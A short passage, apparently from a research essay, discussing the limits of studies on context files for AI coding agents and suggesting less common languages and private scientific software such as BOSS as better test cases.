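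These studies do not test the kind of software where guidance might help most. Both context-file studies used only Python, which models know well, and Gloaguen and colleagues suggest testing less common languages. Khatri also leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent could not work out for itself. Private scientific software such as BOSS would be a good test case.
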